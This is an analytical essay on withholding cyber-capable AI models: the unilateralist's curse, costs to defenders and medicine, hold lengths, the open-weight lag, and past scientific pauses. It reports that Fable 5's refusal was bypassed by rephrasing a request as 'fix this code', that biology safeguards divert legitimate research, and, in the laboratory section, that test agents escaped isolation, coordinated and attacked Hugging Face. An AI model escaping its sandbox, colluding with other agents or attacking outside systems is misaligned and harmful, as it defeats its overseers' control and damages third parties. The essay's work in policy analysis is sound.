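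Suppose five builders each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a harmful model safe to release, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. With twenty builders it is 64%. In general, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is each builder's chance of a mistake and *N* is the number of builders. This risk exists even if no builder is greedy. Real builders earn money from releases, which probably makes them more likely to judge a model safe. If that raises each builder's chance of a mistake to 15%, the chance that at least one of five releases the model is 56%.

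Real builders' mistakes, like the testing institutes', are not fully independent, because builders use many of the same benchmarks and outside evaluators. If all five relied on the same flawed test, the chance of a release would be 5% instead of 23%. If half of each builder's 5% came from a shared mistake, it would be about 14%. Builders also learn something about the danger when they see a rival hold back a similar model, which makes a mistaken release less likely.

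A sensible builder could take its rivals' judgement into account even without knowing what they decided. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies a 1998 result by Feddersen and Pesendorfer about juries. A builder's choice matters only if nobody else releases the capability. In that case the others have presumably judged the release harmful, so the builder should doubt its own judgement.

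In the post's example, 15 agents are each right 75% of the time and consider a harmful release as bad as a missed good one. If they reason this way, an agent who thinks the release would be good goes ahead only about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, this cuts the chance that a harmful release happens from 99% to 43%, but there is an 18% chance that nobody makes a good release. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time, so deciding together works far better than having each agent decide cautiously alone.

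Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also applies when any one party can block an action. If five governments each had a veto over a beneficial release, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there would be a 23% chance that at least one blocked it. The curse is therefore an argument against letting any single party settle the matter, whether by releasing or by refusing. A builder that withholds its own model doesn't settle it, because other builders may still release theirs. A government that binds every builder comes much closer to settling it, so it needs more authority.

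The paper suggests a majority vote among those able to take the action, but notes that this could skew the result, since some people lack the ability only because they thought it too dangerous to develop. A vote among AI builders would leave out every company and country that had decided not to build such a model, so it would probably favour release.

The paper concedes that history seems to count against it. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would presumably have voted against leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret documents about the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the same forum, emphasizes this concession. The paper responds that we may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. Few mavericks of the past could have harmed the whole world at once, so their record is weak evidence about capabilities that can.

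### What defenders lose

The best-known protest against a refusal came from people who defend computer networks. On 14 June 2026, two days after the US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a group of them published "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, led the group. The letter had over 40 signatories that evening (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) and nearly 150 two days later (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

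The signatories argued that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. The details of the bypass support their argument. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* explains that Fable 5 at first refused to review some code for security issues, but complied when Amazon's researchers asked it to "fix this code". A hospital's programmer would type the same words, so it is very hard to block the request for attackers without also blocking it for people who repair software.

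However, the signatories also said, like Anthropic, that other models could find the same flaws. If so, attackers lost little, but defenders could switch models too, which weakens the claim that losing Fable 5 hurt defenders. Both claims can be true if Fable 5 was better at the rest of a defender's work. The letter is good evidence of what experienced professionals feared, but not of how many flaws went unfixed during the 18 days of the order.

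Some signatories also run security companies, and their critics accused them of changing sides. *FreeFable Says the Mythos Monster They Sold You Is a Mouse*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, complains that many of them had argued the opposite nine weeks earlier. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) reports that in April the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance warned that "attackers gain disproportionate benefit" because organisations patch their software too slowly. These positions are compatible, because someone can fear what would happen if everyone got an unguarded model and still object when a government takes a guarded one away from defenders.

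Project Glasswing gives some idea of what organisations without access to Mythos Preview missed. In a May update, Anthropic reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an earlier Claude model.

The results for open-source software are much less impressive. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger of flaws. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings by September, but the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Among flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical in severity, and the maintainers 51.3%. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic claimed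 37,966 findings and the ledger listed 217 fixes, about 0.6%. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, had received 45 reports and checked 34, of which 19 were not vulnerabilities.

The ledger probably undercounts repairs. Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard in September, and Mozilla alone reported more fixes than the ledger lists. But outsiders can't tell which figures are right. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) calls the data "fishy" and objects that Anthropic won't release the details.

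These figures weaken the claim that withholding greatly harms defenders, because a team that can't repair the flaws it already knows about gains little from a longer list. The figures also weaken the case for a long head start, since seven months of restricted access produced so few public repairs. Wider access to a weaker model may have done more. Anthropic reported that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was generally available, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributed this speed largely to customers fixing their own code instead of relying on volunteers. The comparison is loose, since the flaws in customers' code may have been less serious.

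### What patients lose

A refusal can also delay medicine. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledged that, to guard against biological weapons, Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Opus 5, and so "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* explains why dangerous research is hard to separate from medical research. Scientists who develop a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to stop, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom.

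Nobody has a good estimate of how many drugs such limits have delayed. They may have delayed none so far, because researchers still have Opus 5 and all their older methods. But if a withheld model would have made a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year available six months sooner, the refusal would lead to 5,000 deaths, and nobody could identify which people died because of it.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this reasoning much further. He counts only the interests of people alive now, all of whom will otherwise die of something. He therefore compares developing AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this kind of argument for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Even Bostrom, in his abstract, reprinted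 in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), recommends in many cases moving quickly to the capability and then "pausing briefly before full deployment".

His comparison with surgery doesn't settle who should decide. Even a surgeon who is right about the odds needs the patient's consent to operate, but the right to refuse also belongs to the patient. When an AI capability affects the whole world, everyone is in the patient's position.

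### A two-week hold

Suppose a model would bring $100 million of benefits a week and has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, an expected loss of $500 million. If two weeks of tests would catch the danger 70% of the time, a two-week hold would cost $200 million and save an average of $350 million. A six-month hold would cost $2.6 billion and could save at most $500 million on average.

The result changes if the damage could reach $10 trillion, because the expected loss is then $100 billion. Extending the hold from two weeks to six months would cost another $2.4 billion, so it would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of catching the danger by more than 2.4 percentage points. Delay helps only if people use the time. In August, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* urged defenders to use a "limited window". According to Anthropic, a serious flaw takes two weeks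 on average to patch once Mythos Preview has found it, so a two-week hold might be long enough to patch a known emergency but not a backlog of thousands.

The asymmetry argument is strongest for a short hold before release, such as two weeks. The refuser gives up little on everyone's behalf, and a mistaken hold ends by itself. An official or a testing institute could reasonably order one without seeking worldwide consent. A hold of the same length needs a better reason if people already depend on the model or need it during an attack.

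Renewals are the weak point of temporary holds, because 26 consecutive two-week holds block a capability for a year. Each renewal should need more support than the last, or at least new evidence. By the third hold, the urgency that excused the first has usually passed, and there has been time to hear from the people who are going without the capability.

### A permanent ban

A permanent ban gives up the main advantage of refusing, which is that the refuser can easily change course. A legislature can repeal a ban, but it may never learn that the ban was a mistake, because people don't notice the loss of benefits they never had, such as a medicine that was never made.

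For many people, a very long delay is much the same as a ban. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. An 80-year-old patient who might have benefited from it could die before then. The proposal also aims to spread power across more companies and countries, so the group evidently recognises that the terms of a delay matter as well as its length.

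The philosopher Toby Ord would go further than a hold. In an interview with Wiblin, he prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause implies that development will resume automatically, while a moratorium lasts until society decides to resume. This is a sensible default when a single mistake could be final. But it needs a body with the authority to make that decision, because otherwise the moratorium could become a permanent ban that nobody voted for.

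Scientists have ended a moratorium before. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. But they had stopped only their own research. A ban on other people's research would need at least a law, and a ban meant to bind every country would need a treaty.

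### Refusing the public and supplying allies

Supplying a capability to allies is a release, even if the public can't have it. Those who supply it therefore need the authority to permit as well as to refuse. They can't defend the decision as merely declining to impose a risk, because the recipients might misuse the model or let a thief copy it.

A refusal that covers everyone also contains a check on abuse, since the refuser gives up the benefits too, but a refusal with exceptions lacks that check. If the United States gave a hacking model to its own agencies and to allied governments but not to Kenya, a hospital in Nairobi would have no new means of defence, and several governments would have a better means of spying on it. A leader in *The Economist*, reprinted in Mint, warned that if regulators held back several generations of such models, the few with access "would acquire great power".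 It added that a sudden jump in capability when the models were released would cause chaos, because societies adapt better to gradual change.

The best defence of such a refusal is that the recipients' repairs also protect the people who go without. This is a much better reason to supply Mozilla than a spy agency, which may prefer to keep a flaw secret and use it. So anyone who makes exceptions should have to explain what each recipient will do for everybody else, and should let those left out apply. This matters more the longer the exceptions last, because a five-year advantage, unlike a two-week head start, may be hard to reverse.

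The number of people who go without a capability matters too, but less than what each of them loses. Hundreds of millions of people lost Fable 5 in June, but most could use an older model for 18 days. A few dozen hospitals that lost their only warning of an attack would have a stronger complaint. When many people in many countries stand to lose something serious, no single company or government can plausibly speak for all of them.

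### What would change people's minds

Part of the disagreement is moral. Someone who thinks causing a death is much worse than failing to prevent one will favour refusal even if refusing and permitting would lead to the same number of deaths. But much of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could establish.

Supporters of the asymmetry should moderate their view if defenders gain more than attackers when a capable model becomes public. The June order created a small natural experiment in which researchers could compare how many flaws Fable 5's regular users repaired, and how many attacks succeeded, before, during and after the shutdown. The period is short, and the new safeguards complicate the comparison. According to Poireault, Garrity found that attackers are exploiting almost none of the catalogued Glasswing flaws. This may mean that the flaws were less dangerous than Anthropic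 suggested, or that restricting the model worked.

Critics of the asymmetry should soften their position if refusals turn out to do little harm. They could ask drug researchers to log each request that Fable 5's safeguards divert and whether Opus 5 did the job anyway. If it nearly always did, the harm to medicine would be small. The critics' case would also be weaker if a public release led to a wave of attacks before defenders could patch, since nobody can make a stolen medical record private again.

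Both sides would learn from a public record of each hold's reasons, first announced length and actual end date. If most holds ended on time, officials would need little authority to order one. If officials usually renewed holds without new evidence, ordering the first hold should require nearly as much authority as ordering a ban.

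## Whether a refusal counts if others can build the same thing

Sixteen days after Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on many cyber benchmarks. Some people conclude that such a refusal is only symbolic. They argue that if a less careful rival releases a capability that a careful company withheld, the world still gets it, and the careful company loses customers and influence to that rival.

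Amodei makes a similar argument about countries. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes his view that democracies can slow down by no more than American companies' lead over Chinese ones. If they slow down more, Amodei thinks projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead".

Defenders of refusal reply that even a temporary refusal can give people time to make repairs, and that rivals may follow the example. Some also think a company shouldn't release something dangerous even if its rivals would, just as a doctor shouldn't help with a crime even if another doctor would.

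### How long a refusal lasts

OpenAI could still monitor GPT-5.5's users and cut them off, but nobody can do that once a builder publishes the weights of an equally capable model. How far open-weight models trail closed ones is therefore a good measure of how long a refusal lasts.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated this lag in cyber skills for two Chinese models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks that each tested a specific skill, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In longer simulated break-ins, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks. In one simulated break-in, it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even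 when it was released.

AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months overall, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It warns that this doesn't predict how long they will take to match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were unusually large advances. The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both always solved, the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost about $6 per task and Opus 4.6 about $15.

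A newer estimate is at the upper end of that range. In October, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The lag in general ability is shorter. *Open-weight models*, a page of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts it at about three months in October 2025 and an average of four months since January 2026, so the general gap doesn't seem to be closing.

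The Decoder reports another estimate, from Lyptus Research, that open-weight models are about 5.7 months behind the best closed models at hacking. Lyptus measured a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need for it, and found that the length of task the best models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If both figures are right, open-weight models can at any given time handle hacking tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

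It is less clear how long rivals took to match Mythos Preview. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, says that GLM-5.3 reached Mythos Preview's level. Z.ai published its weights at the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Barry's estimate of six to seven months suggests a longer wait, because it would put GLM-5.3 level with models from January or February, before that announcement. Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, also finished AISI's 32-step break-in, but less often than Mythos Preview had. By the end of the summer, open-weight models could probably do some of what Mythos Preview could, but less reliably.

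### What a longer hold adds

Suppose a builder withholds its model, and five months later an equivalent model is released for anyone to download. If the builder holds its model back for three months, defenders get three months to prepare. If it holds the model back for nine, they get only five, because attackers can then download the equivalent. For the last four months, many defenders still can't use the builder's model, even though anyone can get the same capability elsewhere. In general, the time defenders gain is the length of the hold or the time until an equivalent arrives, whichever is shorter.

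Nobody knows *L* in advance. If it is equally likely to be four or seven months, a five-month hold gains 4.5 months on average and a nine-month hold gains 5.5, so the builder would withhold its model for four more months to gain an average of one more month.

A refusal may also make *L* longer, because rivals can't distil a model they can't use. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, withholding a model slows Chinese developers more than releasing it with safeguards would. But the committee wants tougher measures against this practice, and its finding doesn't show how many months they would add. *The Economist*, in a leader reprinted in Mint, expects limits on distillation and a shortage of chips to delay Chinese rivals to Mythos by "months, or a year at most".

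Defenders also need time to deliver their repairs, because a public fix can show attackers where the flaw is. In a test that Epoch AI published on 29 October, GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. So a hold that lasts just long enough for developers to write their repairs is too short.

Lambert doubts that the time was worth much. He wrote in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, since little had changed in the month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". By the end of October, Lambert largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it".

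His argument has a gap even without the events of October. Attackers got GLM-5.3 after Glasswing's partners had spent almost five months looking for flaws and fixing them. A leak in April would have given the partners no such head start. So the calm in September doesn't show whether the hold was unnecessary or whether it worked.

### Whether rivals follow

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills. Until then, only selected security partners could use it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that this restriction was temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models.

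Other Chinese companies went further in the autumn. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of new models, and that Alibaba launched its latest flagship model without publishing the weights. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that DeepSeek may also stop publishing models that are at or beyond the frontier in a dangerous area, unless it finds a margin of safety in its own analysis.

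This is good evidence that rivals don't always release what a careful company withholds, but much weaker evidence that they were copying Anthropic. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, which gave Chinese companies a more immediate reason not to release such tools. Webster (2026) had noted in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that Chinese leaders stress both openness and control and had not settled how to balance them.

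The Chinese restrictions may also be less effective than they appear. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot removed dangerous cyber material when it made a new model, but the model still scored only a few points below Mythos 5 on a key benchmark. An export ban would keep a capability from foreigners while leaving it available to Chinese agencies, much as the American order in June was written to preserve access for Americans.

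### What earlier scientific pauses had in common

Biologists have refused to do some kinds of work even though colleagues elsewhere could have done it.

| Case | What they refused | Who refused | How long | Whether it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Certain experiments, such as giving bacteria toxin genes they didn't already have | Eleven American scientists, who asked colleagues worldwide to join them | July 1974 to February 1975 | Yes; nobody is known to have broken it |
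| H5N1 bird flu | Experiments that could make the virus spread more easily between mammals | 39 flu researchers from several countries | January 2012 to January 2013 | Yes, among those who signed |
| Heritable genome editing | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Scientific bodies and many governments | Since 2018, with no end date | So far; no confirmed births since the three in China |

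The flu researchers announced a 60-day pause, but it lasted a year. It covered only new experiments. Journals published the two disputed studies in May and June 2012, so other scientists could learn from the results while the pause was still in force.

Heritable genome editing is the best test of whether a refusal can hold after someone defies it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited as embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to do something similar, but Russia's health ministry called it premature, and there is no evidence that he went ahead. In a 2020 survey, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited using genome-edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five with exceptions,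 and that none explicitly permitted it.

In each case, scientists refused a narrow act they could describe in a sentence. Few people could do it, and most of them knew one another. They depended on universities, public funders and journals, which could punish anyone who went ahead anyway. Waiting cost them little money. The two pauses ended once scientists had agreed on precautions or governments had begun to issue them, while the refusal of heritable editing has lasted longer with the support of criminal law.

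AI builders, by contrast, can earn billions from a model without publishing how they made it. Hacking skill is also hard to separate from programming skill. Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks, but the company's model page, *GLM-5.3*, says the capability "developed faster than we expected". A builder may not know it has created a dangerous capability until it tests the finished model, whereas a biologist can decide not to put a toxin gene into a bacterium.

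### A capability that stays in the laboratory

A builder that refuses to release a model still has the model. In July 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a test of their cyber skills. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a model that found previously unknown flaws, escaped its test environment and entered another company's live network. After an independent investigation, METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

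Even a permanent ban on releasing that model would not have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI would have had to refuse to train the model, or refuse to test it without better isolation. Outside testers face the same danger. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at AISI, though it didn't try to attack other organisations' websites.

Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in because safeguards on leading American models kept them from helping. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

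The difference between withholding a release and pausing development also matters for Amodei's argument. A company that withholds a release loses sales but keeps its technical lead, because its engineers can still use the model. Only a pause in development reduces the lead. For example, if American companies were seven months ahead, as Finke assumes, and stopped training for three months while Chinese companies continued at the same pace, their lead would shrink to about four months. Withholding a release therefore sacrifices less than pausing development, but it doesn't remove the danger from the model's use inside the laboratory.

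Qian also questions how policymakers use the argument about the lead. She asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. If no lead is large enough, the argument rules out ever slowing down.

### Lacking power or lacking standing

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who badly needs work and can get a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he declines, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. If only the outcome matters, George should take the job. Williams thought it also mattered that George is responsible for what he does in a way that he isn't for what the other person does.

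George can't stop the research, but he is still entitled to decline the job. Likewise, a builder that withholds its own model doesn't start to owe it to anyone when a rival releases something similar. The builder can be entitled to refuse even when refusing is unwise, as it may be if a more careless company takes the market instead.

Unlike a company that merely declines to supply its own model, a government that restricts other people has to show that the restriction will probably work, at least for long enough to be useful. Suppose a health officer detains a traveller to keep an infection off an island. If the infection is already common there, she may still have the legal power to detain him, but she no longer has a good reason to. Similarly, if other available models could do the same things as Fable 5, as Anthropic says, the US government had a much weaker claim that people ought to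 respect its order.

Kenya can't stop an American release, but it still has a claim to a warning because the release could harm Kenyan hospitals. If only countries that could stop a release had the right to object, the countries least able to protect themselves would be excluded.

### Who controls something rivals can't replace

A refusal lasts longer if the refuser controls something that rivals need and can't quickly get elsewhere. Qian argues that for China this means advanced chips and memory. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't turn the extra power into computing without the chips. If they are willing to accept the losses, the American government and the few companies that make chips or chipmaking machines can therefore slow Chinese builders in a way that Anthropic can't.

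Control over chips has less effect on models that already exist. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and released it about two months later. Through further training alone, Z.ai more than doubled the model's scores on tests of exploiting flaws. Further training also needs chips, and it takes up a growing share of all computing at OpenAI and Anthropic. But anyone who has downloaded a strong open-weight model can skip the expensive first stage of training.

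The Chinese government has a different kind of control, because most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies. The House Homeland Security Committee found that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. If China stopped its companies from publishing their most capable models, an open equivalent of the next Mythos might take much longer than five months to arrive. Such a ban could do more to prolong the effect of an American company's refusal than anything the company could do itself.

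The committee also recommends building an American alternative to the Chinese models. If that meant publishing the weights of a model equally good at hacking, the time gained by withholding closed models would shrink again. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models for cyber risk doesn't yet cover open-source ones.
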